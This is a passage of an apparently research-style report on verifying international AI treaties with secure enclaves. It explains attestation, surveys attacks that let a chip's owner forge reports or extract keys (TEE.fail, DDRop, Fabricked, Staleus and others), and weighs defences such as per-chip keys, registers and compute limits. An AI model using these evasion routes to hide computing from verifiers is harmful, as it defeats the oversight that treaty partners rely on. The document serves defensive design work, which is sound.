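# Designing AI treaty verification that still works when individual secure enclaves are broken

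## What is an enclave, and what would a treaty ask it to prove?

Governments that agree to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to check each other's compliance. Most proposals start with hardware. Developing a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working for months, and these chips are physical objects that draw power, fill buildings and come from a small number of factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms that regulators or treaty partners might use, reports that as of April 2026 the proposals had not gone beyond concepts and early negotiation.

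Many of the chips already contain one of those mechanisms, a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. It can also produce a signed report of the software it loaded, a procedure called attestation, so that someone can check remotely what the machine started running. A treaty could require such reports from every large AI data centre. But researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, and under a treaty the machine's owner would have a reason to break them. The verification therefore has to be designed to work even when some of the enclaves have failed.

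### From the server to the signed report

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the same few arithmetic operations on very many numbers at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), so named because they were first used to draw images. They depend on an ordinary central processor (CPU) to run the operating system and send them work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a typical current server, in which two Intel CPUs send work to eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs over a connection called PCIe. The GPUs exchange data with each other over a separate connection called NVLink. A large AI data centre holds hundreds or thousands of such servers.

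On an ordinary server, whoever runs the machine can read everything on it. Operators usually divide a server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, using a program called a hypervisor that can read the memory of them all. An enclave blocks that access. In Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the current designs for servers, the enclave is a whole virtual machine. The CPU generates a key for it, and a circuit on the CPU encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to the memory chips. The hypervisor still assigns memory and processor time, but anyone who uses it to read the enclave's memory gets only encrypted data.

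GPUs need a different arrangement, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains in a study of NVIDIA's H100. A GPU has to hold its data unencrypted to calculate with them, so a firewall shuts the host computer out of the GPU's protected memory, and encryption protects the data that cross the PCIe connection.

Attestation also relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software and adds the result to a running record, called the measurement.

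NVIDIA's GPUs sign their measurements so that an outsider can rely on them. During manufacture, the company burns a different secret identity key into fuses on each chip. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and the hashes of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. On request, it returns a report of 64 records, each containing the hash of one component, and signs the report with the attestation key. The request should include a fresh random number, which the signature also covers, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report.

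A signature from an unknown key proves little, so the report comes with a chain of certificates, which are signed statements in which the holder of one key vouches for another. NVIDIA's chain has five certificates. The GPU's identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, an NVIDIA authority signs the certificate for the identity key, and the chain ends at a root certificate that NVIDIA signed for itself. The verifier follows the chain up to the root, asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificates, and compares the report's hashes with a list of approved values that also comes from NVIDIA.

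The root of trust is the hardware, key or authority that must be trustworthy for all the other checks to work. Here it is the secret in the chip and, ultimately, the manufacturer. Anyone who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign false reports in its name. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that anyone with the power to certify new keys can produce valid reports with any content, without having a chip.

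Speed is not much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, found that protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent when well-configured software ran finished models, and by 10 to 13 per cent when eight GPUs trained one. They assumed the security worked and measured only the slowdown. Their runs also show that GPU enclaves can work together, which Ansari still described as not yet possible in April 2026. However, they used only eight GPUs in one box, while a frontier training run uses thousands, and they did not test traffic between servers.

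### Three questions about declared computing

Writers on treaty verification borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the state, with its companies, that owns the machines and must show compliance. The verifier is the state or international body that checks the prover's claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that each state in an agreement between rivals may have to play both roles.

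The prover begins by declaring what its chips have done. An entry might state that at a certain time a certain server ran model M on input X and produced output Y, with hashes standing in for the model and the data. Each hash is a commitment, which binds the prover to data that it may have to show later. The verifier then wants to know whether the declarations are accurate, whether the declared workloads follow the rules, and whether anything is missing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the last question in two, because a state could hide work on declared chips or hide a whole cluster of chips. They add that a rational cheat picks the route least likely to be detected, so a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

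Of these questions, enclaves help most with accuracy, because a signed report can tie an output to the hash of the program and model that produced it. Showing that the rules were followed takes more than a matching hash, which shows only that the machine loaded a particular program. A competent person must also have read that program, or tested that model, and found that it complies. Enclaves can help with the testing by running the verifier's tests on the prover's model while hiding the tests from the prover and the model from the verifier. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

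The reports do not prove completeness even if every enclave works perfectly. Many proposals set a compute threshold, a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the two usual units, which are total arithmetic operations and operations per second. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Its owner declares that the GPUs only run approved models, and virtual machines throughout the building send valid reports of the approved software.

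The owner still controls the hypervisor, however, and can use it to start a second virtual machine on the same server, with different software and no monitoring. The two virtual machines are isolated by design, so software in the first cannot observe the second, and the first one's report has no entry for it. The owner does not need to break an enclave or forge a report to do this. If the hidden work takes 1 per cent of the site's capacity, equivalent to 14 minutes a day on every GPU, it averages 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. After 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, just under four months, it would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed.

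Baker and colleagues outline a possible fix. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, could lock in place a layer of software that records every workload on the chip, across all its virtual machines. Each report would then cover a whole chip instead of one virtual machine. This would require a form of secure boot that the owner cannot switch off undetected, and it would still cover only the chips the verifier knows about, not those in undeclared buildings.

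### When the owner is the suspect

Chip companies built server enclaves for cloud computing, where a customer rents a machine and does not want the operator's staff or another customer's program to read its data. The vendors treat the operator's software as hostile, but they promise much less protection against an operator who physically tampers with the machine. Researchers showed in 2025 that they could access protected data by tapping the connection between a server's processor and its memory. AMD answered in a bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) kept to the same position for its own processors. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs that also excludes an attacker who opens the chip's package to probe the wiring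 inside, because this is difficult and would probably ruin the chip.

These exclusions are defensible for a cloud service. The operator's income depends on the reports being trustworthy, and its locked cages, cameras and staff rules can contain the danger of a rogue employee physically tampering with the hardware.

A treaty removes each of these protections. The prover owns the building, employs the guards, and has as long as it likes. It can destroy a hundred chips while learning how to open the next one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, frame their analysis around the United States and China checking each other, and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against states with such resources. The enclave also has a different job. In the cloud, it protects the customer's data from the machine's owner. Under a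 treaty, most of the data already belongs to the owner, and the enclave must keep the owner from obtaining the attestation key.

If the manufacturer is headquartered in the prover's country, the government there may be able to make it certify false keys. If it is headquartered in the verifier's country, the prover has reason to fear a hidden back door. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable. Harack and colleagues judge it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished chip made with the most advanced processes, except perhaps with techniques that destroy it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of checks during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

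Much of the design is also secret. When Gu and colleagues switched an H100 into its protected mode and scanned the control registers that the host can address, 1,042 locations still returned values, and no public document explains what those locations do. This doesn't prove there is a weakness, but a verifier would have to trust NVIDIA that there isn't one.

Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation that vendors sell to cloud customers and the kind that would resist a state with physical access. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the current and next generation of AI chips. They think the chips' security features are unlikely to be robust, though they might prove good enough. Neither assessment gives a state much reason to stake its security on enclaves remaining unbroken.

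### What it means to survive a broken enclave

Ansari proposes requiring hardware that reveals tampering, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of nuclear material, visits sites, takes environmental samples and monitors by camera. Diverting material is still possible, but the agency would probably detect it. Detection alone is not enough for AI chips, however, because a single flaw may affect a whole product line at once. A verification scheme survives the compromise of an enclave if it passes four tests.

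1. The break reaches few machines. A state that extracts the key from one chip should be able to forge reports for that chip and no other. Theft of a manufacturer's certifying key fails this test outright, since the thief can then vouch for as many false identities as it likes.

2. The break is likely to be noticed. Baker and colleagues ask of secure boot only that nobody can disable it discreetly. If the hardware merely keeps the traces of tampering, they add, inspectors have to visit at random and look for them.

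3. Other evidence still stands. Harack and colleagues describe two ways of producing commitments about a data centre's work, one from the enclaves in its chips and one from separate hardware in its network, and suggest running both because they have different roots of trust. A second enclave from the same manufacturer would add far less, as one flaw or one coerced company could defeat both.

4. Trust can be restored. Sometimes new firmware is enough. In December 2025 AMD released updates, listed in its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, against an attack that might have let an intruder run code on the chip's own security processor. The attack needed physical access, so AMD regarded it as outside its threat model and issued the updates anyway. Flaws in the silicon itself are another matter, because the owner usually has to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues put the price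 of replacing 4 million H100 GPUs, about as many data-centre GPUs as NVIDIA shipped in 2023, at $120 billion.

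## What does a cheating state gain from breaking one enclave?

A treaty negotiator needs to know what a machine's owner can do after breaking its enclave. Researchers usually classify attacks by technique, which is a poor guide to this. For example, TEE.fail, an attack that researchers disclosed in October 2025, only intercepts the traffic between a processor and its memory. On AMD processors, it exposed a secret key that a program was using inside the enclave, which is a problem for whoever runs the program. On Intel processors, it exposed a key that could undermine a treaty, because it can sign false attestation reports on any computer.

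A successful attack may let the owner read protected data, alter a workload while it runs, forge the broken machine's reports, or extract a key and use it to sign reports anywhere. Many attacks allow more than one of these.

### Leaked secrets and false evidence

A cheating state usually gains least from reading protected data, because most of the data on its machines is its own. There are two exceptions. If the verifier runs secret tests in an enclave, a state that can read them can train its model to pass. If the state can read the enclave's attestation key, it can forge attestations.

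Otherwise, leaks mainly endanger the prover. Under a treaty, it might have to load a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, into an enclave on a machine run by the verifier or a neutral body. An operator who could read the enclave could copy the model. Skyfall, a software attack on AMD processors made public in November 2026, shows how serious a read-only break can be. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers recovered a test virtual machine's disk-encryption key, which would let an attacker read everything on the disk. They had modified the machine to make this easier, though they say a real attacker would not need to.

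The verifier's main worry is false evidence. An owner who can write to an enclave's memory can start the approved program, collect an accurate attestation report, and then replace the program. The report's signature and hash would still be valid, because attestation records what the machine loaded and not later changes, so the verifier would wrongly conclude that the approved program was still running.

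If the owner can forge the machine's reports, it doesn't have to start the approved program. The machine loads forbidden software, and its chip signs a report containing the approved program's hash. But the owner needs the chip for every signature, so the false reports can come only from machines the owner has broken.

With an extracted key, a laptop can sign the reports while the server they describe does forbidden work, sits in another building, or is switched off. The owner can also remove the attack equipment once it has the key. It cannot use one chip's key to sign as another chip, so a verifier with a register of chips might notice if reports for several servers carry the same chip's identity.

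### What the recent attacks achieved

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) used physical access to an Intel server and control of its software to extract a key that could sign any report on any computer. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) altered protected workloads on Intel and AMD servers and forged an Intel server's reports. It required one brief physical visit and control of the software afterwards.

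Four other attacks needed no physical access. All target the interconnect that carries data between the parts of AMD's processors. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware to read and alter a protected virtual machine and forge reports. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) used control of the hypervisor to forge reports and open protected virtual machines to inspection. With the same access, *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) read and altered a virtual machine that had passed attestation. *Mior* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a plug-in device such as a graphics card could read and alter a protected virtual machine and forge reports.

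The table orders the results by how much they would help a cheating state.

| Attack | What the owner gains | Access | Repeat on each machine? | Would a remote verifier see anything? | Can firmware repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall (AMD) | Reads protected data | Software | Yes, with the same code | No | Yes, AMD has issued updates |
| Staleus (AMD) | Reads and alters a running workload | Software | Yes, with the same code | No | AMD accepts the flaw as in scope and has issued an advisory |
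| Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior (AMD) | Alters workloads and forges the machine's reports | Software | Yes, with the same code | No | Yes for Fabricked and Mior; AMD has issued an advisory on BreakFAST |
| DDRop (Intel) | Alters workloads and forges the machine's reports | One physical visit, then software | Yes, with a device in each server | No | Intel's stricter memory setting does not stop the forgery |
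| TEE.fail (Intel) | Takes a key that signs reports anywhere | Physical and software | Only to obtain another chip's identity | No | No, for current processors |

The fifth column is the most troubling for a treaty. The Intel machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked had the status "UpToDate", which indicates to a remote verifier that it has all the current security fixes. Schlüter and colleagues report that none of SEV-SNP's own mechanisms detected their attack. A state also would not have to risk many failed attempts that might look suspicious. BreakFAST and Staleus succeeded every time, and The Hacker News reports that Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts.

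Once a firmware update that fixes the flaw is available, the verifier can refuse any machine that has not installed it, because each machine's report includes its firmware version. Before then, the verifier has no reason to suspect a machine whose report looks normal.

DDRop also shows that a defence designed for cloud customers may be of little use to a verifier. Intel offers a stricter memory setting that protects a customer from a hostile operator by stopping one virtual machine from tampering with another's data. But De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the operator could still forge the report of a virtual machine it had started itself, and under a treaty the suspect starts all the virtual machines.

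These attacks broke the central processors that send work to AI chips, not the chips themselves, but that can be enough to defeat the chips' attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads with no protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek, in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, that NVIDIA's scheme relies on the processor's enclave as its trust anchor. A verifier therefore cannot rely on a GPU's report if the processor beside it can misreport which GPU it is using.

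Breaking one machine can also compromise others that share its secrets. Secret, a blockchain network, kept one master key in the enclaves of all the computers that validate its transactions. Chuang and colleagues attacked a single enclave and obtained the master key, which gave them the whole network's confidential data without needing a forged report. A treaty system that put the same decryption key in every monitored server would have the same weakness, even if every chip had its own attestation key.

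### Why a treaty cannot exclude physical attacks

AMD and Intel responded to TEE.fail by noting that they exclude physical attacks from scope. AMD gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for not fixing another physical attack. But it accepted BreakFAST and Staleus as in scope, because they need only software that SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. AMD is thus responsible for addressing false reports made with software, while both vendors leave those made with a device on the memory connection to the operator.

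The two false reports do equal damage to a verifier. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs, including a rogue technician, tampering during delivery, and a government order. A government that controls the data centre already has that access. Adopting the vendors' exclusion would mean assuming that the prover never opens its own servers.

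Operators on some blockchain networks already have reason to attack their own machines. These networks let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever their machine is. One of them, BuilderNet, uses Intel enclaves to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and processes millions of dollars each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of other users without being caught. The network's security depended on protection against such attacks, which the vendors had never promised.

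After the disclosure, several such networks started checking where machines are located. Some require proof that a machine is in a recognised cloud data centre, and a stricter option is to accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. These remedies work if someone other than the prover controls the building. Under a treaty, the prover controls it, so a list of secure locations would be of little use unless the verifier could inspect or guard them.

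The parties also cannot expect a software update to fix the problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of its current processors through microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. The researchers expect attacks on the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future. If a treaty relied on today's servers, the parties would have to assume that the owner can break any one of them.

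### Three cases to design against

In the simplest case, a cheating state physically breaks one machine, which gains it less than the attacks might suggest. In the earlier example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the treaty threshold is 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If each report covers a whole chip, so that the owner cannot hide work in a second virtual machine, a server with eight GPUs would need almost four years to reach the threshold in secret. To reach it in just under four months, the owner would have to break 13 servers and connect them.

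Thirteen servers is not many for a state, particularly as the equipment for both physical attacks is cheap. But each additional server means more work and more for an inspector to find.

A software break that works on a whole product generation is much worse. If all 1,250 servers in the data centre have the flaw, the owner can run the same code on each, and the full site would pass the threshold in about 28 hours. Such flaws are not rare. *RMPocalypse* (2025) reports an attack that works on all three generations of AMD processors that support SEV-SNP. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* confirms that Staleus affects the company's fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC server processors. Software attacks can yield keys as well as forged reports. Researchers have used software to extract the secret seed from which an older AMD chip derives its attestation keys.

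These flaws can stay hidden for a long time. The older of the two processors on which Schlüter and Shinde confirmed Staleus went on sale in November 2022, nearly three years before they told AMD about the flaw. AMD learned of BreakFAST in September 2025, and the public learned of it in May 2026. A state that had found either flaw independently could have used it during that time, and a verifier who didn't know about the flaw would have kept accepting the reports.

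Repairing one flaw may leave a similar one in place. AMD's fix for Fabricked does not address Mior, which is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that more such flaws are likely to go unnoticed because the interconnect's settings involve dozens of components and nobody can test every combination. The lack of a matching series of attacks on Intel is weak evidence that its processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's equivalent checks but found it infeasible because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented.

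The last case is the theft or misuse of the manufacturer's certifying key. None of the attacks above obtained one. TEE.fail comes closest, because Chuang and colleagues took a key that Intel had certified and used it to certify their own attestation keys. This worked because all of Intel's attestation depends on a single component that Intel signs. The manufacturer's certifying key is one level higher and is not in the server, so a state could not get it by opening servers. The state would need a spy, a break-in at the manufacturer, or the legal power to give the company orders.

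Besides inventing identities, a state with that key could certify a false attestation key in the name of a chip already on the verifier's register. It could then move real chips to an undeclared building while a few ordinary computers sent reports in their place. New firmware would not fix this, and the manufacturer would have to replace the key and certify its genuine chips again. The verifier would also need a way to tell which chips were genuine without relying on the old certificates.

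## Can separate keys in every chip stop one break from spreading?

A thief who steals one secret may be able to impersonate one chip or many, depending on how the chips got their keys. A designer can put the same secret in every chip, compute each chip's key from a master secret, or give each chip an independent random key.

Derived keys are all computed from one master secret, M. For example, chip 57 might receive the key H(M, 57), where H is a hash function. Nobody can work back from that key to M, so a thief who breaks into chip 57 learns nothing about chip 58's key. But anyone who obtains M can compute the key of every chip.

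| Arrangement | A theft from one machine exposes | A theft from the manufacturer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| One secret in every machine | Every machine | Every machine |
| Chip keys derived from a master secret | One machine, provided the master secret never enters the chips | Every machine, including those not yet built |
| Independent random key in each chip | One machine | No machines, unless the manufacturer kept copies of the keys |

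AMD uses something close to derived keys for cloud providers. It keeps a secret seed for each registered provider and derives from it a key that the provider's processors can use to sign reports (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The seed stays with AMD, so breaking into a server does not reveal it.

Random keys may be less independent than they seem. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either each chip's attestation key or the secret it is derived from. If a company keeps a list of a million random keys, anyone who copies the list can sign for all million chips.

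### What shared secrets cost Secret and PowerDVD

The blockchain network Secret had lost its master secret once before TEE.fail. In *SoK: SGX.Fail*, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues studied products that relied on SGX, an older Intel design in which the enclave holds a single program. They bought a server with a processor flaw that Intel had disclosed in August 2022, and registered the server with the network. Two months after the disclosure, Intel's attestation service still rated the affected machines as trusted.

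The researchers extracted a 32-byte seed from this one server. Every enclave on the network shared that seed, and it had not changed since the network began, so it could decrypt old transactions as well as new ones. Secret then switched to a new seed, but that could not make the old transactions private again. Secret also kept sharing one master key among all its machines, and Chuang and colleagues later extracted that key too.

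The maker of PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, ran a server that sent disc-decryption keys to any PC with an acceptable attestation report. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel processor that lacked security updates. They used it to forge a report, and the server sent the disc keys to a program running outside any enclave. Intel's service had marked the processor as out of date, but PowerDVD accepted such machines because many of its customers would have struggled to install the updates. The researchers advised the company to divide its users into small groups with different disc keys, so that it could cancel a leaked key without cutting off everyone else.

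### AMD's versioned keys

AMD's server processors have keys that differ between firmware versions as well as between chips. In AMD's earlier enclaves, each chip kept one attestation key for life. An owner could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and sign reports that falsely listed the latest firmware version. Updating the firmware did not prevent this, because the key stayed the same.

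SEV-SNP, which AMD introduced in 2021, changed this. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes how the processor combines a secret unique to the chip with its firmware version numbers to produce the attestation key, which AMD then certifies. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) sets out the calculation, which consists of repeated hashing.

Suppose there are only three firmware versions. Let R be the chip's secret root seed and H a hash function. For each version v, the chip derives its attestation key from a value T<sub>v</sub>. It sets T<sub>3</sub> = R and computes each lower value by hashing the one above it, so T<sub>v−1</sub> = H(T<sub>v</sub>).

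| Firmware version | Value behind its key | Versions a thief with this value can sign for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | T<sub>3</sub> = R | 3, 2 and 1 |
| 2 | T<sub>2</sub> = H(R) | 2 and 1 |
| 1 | T<sub>1</sub> = H(H(R)) | 1 |

When the machine starts, code built permanently into the chip reads R, hashes it down to the value for the installed version, and blocks further access to R. An attacker who breaks version 1 can therefore get T<sub>1</sub>. To sign as version 2, the attacker would need an input whose hash is T<sub>1</sub>, and finding one is infeasible. Computing an older version's value from a newer one is easy, and AMD allows it on purpose so that an updated machine can still sign as an older version for customers who are not ready for the new one. The real chain runs from version 0 to version 255, and the processor runs a separate chain for each layer of firmware.

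This lets a verifier restore trust after a firmware flaw. Once it stops accepting version 1, every key that attackers took from version 1 is useless. The verifier has to set the minimum version itself, because the machine's owner can choose to report an older version than the one installed.

The scheme depends on keeping R secret. In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported that software alone can extract R from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Anyone who has R can compute the chip's keys for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released, so no update can lock them out.

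R is different in every chip, so each extraction exposes only one processor. But the owner can repeat the extraction on every Milan processor in the building, without the physical tampering that earlier extractions of the seed required. The protection from separate keys therefore depends on how much effort each extraction takes.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step of the attack as a legacy issue that the company dealt with in 2021 and that is impossible on modern firmware. This would reassure a cloud customer whose provider keeps its machines up to date, but not a verifier, because the owner of a Milan server can go back to the old firmware. Shen and Qin carried out the attack only on Milan, and found that AMD's next two designs have an extra check that blocks the first step.

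### Limiting what a copied key can do

A stolen key is a short piece of data that a thief can copy to any number of computers. If a verifier checked only that each signature led back to the manufacturer's root certificate, the thief could use one key to sign for all 10,000 GPUs in the earlier example.

Some older Intel processors would have made such copying very hard to notice. Van Schaik and colleagues describe a signature scheme that Intel designed for privacy, which can prove that a signature came from a genuine Intel chip without revealing which one. A treaty needs reports that identify the chip, so that the verifier can keep a register of declared chips, limit how much computing each key may report, and look for the same key in two places.

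Cloud companies already use registers of this kind. Google publishes one for its own machines, and Flashbots, an organisation that develops software for Ethereum, uses it to check whether a processor belongs to Google. In Sakurai's design, which covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each chip's permanent ID number. The verifier compares this number with the one that accompanies the attestation report. A forger with a stolen key cannot substitute another chip's number, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The comparison took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

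In that design, however, each organisation vouches for its own machines, and Sakurai assumes that the organisation protects them from physical attack. Under a treaty, the party being verified would therefore control the list of trusted machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a better model. Several independent organisations run its register, a new entry needs a majority vote, and members may have to see the machine in person before they approve it.

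A GPU that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can do at most 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day. If the day's reports signed with its key add up to more than that, at least one of them is false. The verifier can conclude this without knowing which report is false or where the extra computing took place.

With a register and a limit in place, an owner with one stolen key would need almost 32 years to secretly pass the treaty threshold, because the key can cover for only one GPU. If the key could cover for the whole site, the owner would need about 28 hours.

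The verifier can catch a careless cheat by looking for two machines that use the same key. Their reports might, for example, show one chip loading two different models at the same moment. The verifier should also record which GPUs belong with which central processor. Chuang and colleagues passed off another computer's GPU report as their own, and such a record would have shown that the GPU was in the wrong server or not on the register.

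A cheater can avoid these conflicts by stopping the real chip from reporting and letting only the copy report. The verifier then receives consistent reports of one chip doing one chip's worth of approved work. The register and the limit still confine the fraud to that chip, but detecting it requires evidence from outside the chip.

### A key identifies a chip, not a place

As Rezabek (2026) points out, an attestation report certifies the processor's model, its firmware revision and the software it launched, but gives no evidence of where the processor is. In 2026, researchers showed that this gap also affects the connections between verifiers and enclaves.

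Secure websites use a protocol called TLS. The server presents a certificate that proves its name, and the two sides agree on keys to encrypt their traffic. Confidential computing products often use a variant, attested TLS, in which the server sends an attestation report in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what software the server is running but not whose server it is.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) mathematically analysed two such protocols, one from Intel and one a draft internet standard. They found that an attacker could divert a connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave. An attacker who has broken one enclave anywhere could therefore use it against every connection of this kind.

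Later work found the same kind of weakness in products in use. Sardar's talk on *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes relay attacks, in which an attacker passes a genuine server's report to the client while the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. One affected product, an AI service from Meta, had undergone an extensive outside security review. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented relaying. Sardar and colleagues propose sending the report after the two sides set up the connection, and are still analysing whether this is secure.

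A treaty verifier might send secret tests to a declared server, and the prover might divert them to a machine with a broken enclave and read them. To prevent this, the verifier should choose a chip in advance and reject reports from any other. Sakurai recommends a similar check for cloud customers and argues that it also defeats relay attacks as long as nobody can physically attack the registered machines.

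A treaty cannot rely on that condition. A prover that has stolen the expected chip's key can answer as that chip from anywhere. It can also move the chip to another building, and the signatures will look the same. Confirming a chip's location requires separate evidence.

### Revocation

When a verifier learns of a theft, it can revoke whatever the theft compromised. If the attacker took a key from old AMD firmware, refusing that firmware version is enough. If the attacker took the root seed, the verifier has to refuse the chip. The hardest case is an attack that works on a whole processor type and leaves no sign of which chips the owner has broken, because the verifier has to refuse every chip of that type or accept reports that may be false.

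Experience with SGX suggests that verifiers will be tempted to wait before they stop trusting unrepaired machines. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked how quickly six computer makers offered updates for six serious SGX flaws. The typical maker took 52 days after a flaw became public to cover half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. For the flaw that exposed Secret's seed, Intel had planned to stop trusting unrepaired machines as late as March 2023, seven months after disclosing the flaw. Intel moved the date up to November 2022 for some machines only after the researchers reported their attack.

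The delay puts a verifier in the same position as PowerDVD's maker. If the verifier refuses unrepaired machines at once, it may have no acceptable reports from most of a country's data centres for two months. If it keeps accepting reports from those machines, the prover has two months to exploit a publicly known flaw.

The verifier can at least avoid waiting for the manufacturer to revoke a chip. Sakurai's design lets the keeper of the register do so directly, and checking the list of revoked chips added less than a millisecond. That would work well for a few stolen keys, but it would not remove the dilemma over a flaw in a whole product line.

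Revoking a leaked key also does not show which of its earlier reports were genuine. The verifier has to doubt every report signed with that key since the theft, and it may not know when the theft happened. To find out what the chip did in that time, the verifier needs records that do not depend on the chip's signature.

### Keys the manufacturer never sees

A chip can generate its own key pair from random electrical noise and release only the public key, which the manufacturer then certifies. The manufacturer never has the secret key and so cannot leak it.

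Another source is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that produces a number from tiny irregularities in the chip. Some memory cells, for instance, tend to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on slight differences between their transistors. The pattern varies from chip to chip but stays nearly the same in any one chip. With some error correction, the chip can derive the same key from this pattern at every start, so it does not have to store the key while it is off.

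Both methods remove the manufacturer's list of secrets as a target, but they do not protect a key while the chip is using it. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's key by watching memory traffic during a signing operation. A key from a physical unclonable function would be just as exposed if the processor handled it the same way.

Physical unclonable functions, which derive keys from a chip's physical irregularities, only partly remove the need to trust whoever issues the keys. Gloria Z suggests they might remove it by binding each identity to a physical chip, but somebody still has to record which public key belongs to which chip. A remote verifier cannot tell a key derived this way from one the manufacturer generated on an office computer, so whoever certifies the keys can still certify keys for chips that don't exist.

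A register limits this power, but how much depends on what it records. Sakurai chose ID numbers because AMD's and Intel's keys change with firmware updates, so a register of keys would need constant revision. But if the register holds only ID numbers, a dishonest certifier could issue a false key under a real chip's number. Recording the public keys as well would expose the substitution, provided the verifier could recognise a legitimate new key after an update.

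AMD's hash chain offers a way to check that a new key belongs to a registered chip. An updated chip can still compute its older keys, so the verifier could send it a fresh random number and ask for two reports containing that number, one signed with the new key and one with the key already on the register. A certifier that had invented the new key could not produce the older signature unless it had also broken into the chip.

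Comparing a chip's key with an earlier one does not help when the chip first joins the register, because there is no earlier key. Suppose a state controls the certifier and buys 10,000 chips. It could install 9,000 in the declared data centre, invent identities for another 1,000, and send the other 1,000 real chips to a secret site. The verifier would have 10,000 valid identities, matching the number sold. If any one state can control the certifying key, catching this would require someone the verifier trusts to watch each physical chip sign a newly chosen number before it goes on the register.

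## Does attacking thousands of chips cost enough to deter a state?

Separate keys force a cheating state to attack chips one at a time. This deters the state only if each attack is expensive or risky. The expense of breaking n machines is

total cost = F + (n × c)

where F is the fixed cost of finding an attack that works and c is the cost of using it on one more machine. For a physical attack, c covers equipment, a technician's time and any chips ruined along the way. For a software attack it is close to zero, because the owner copies the same code to every machine.

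The state also risks being caught. If each machine has a probability p of giving the operation away, and these risks are independent, the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If attacking a machine carries a 1 per cent risk of exposure, a state that attacks a hundred machines has a 63 per cent chance of being exposed.

### The price of a hundred accelerators

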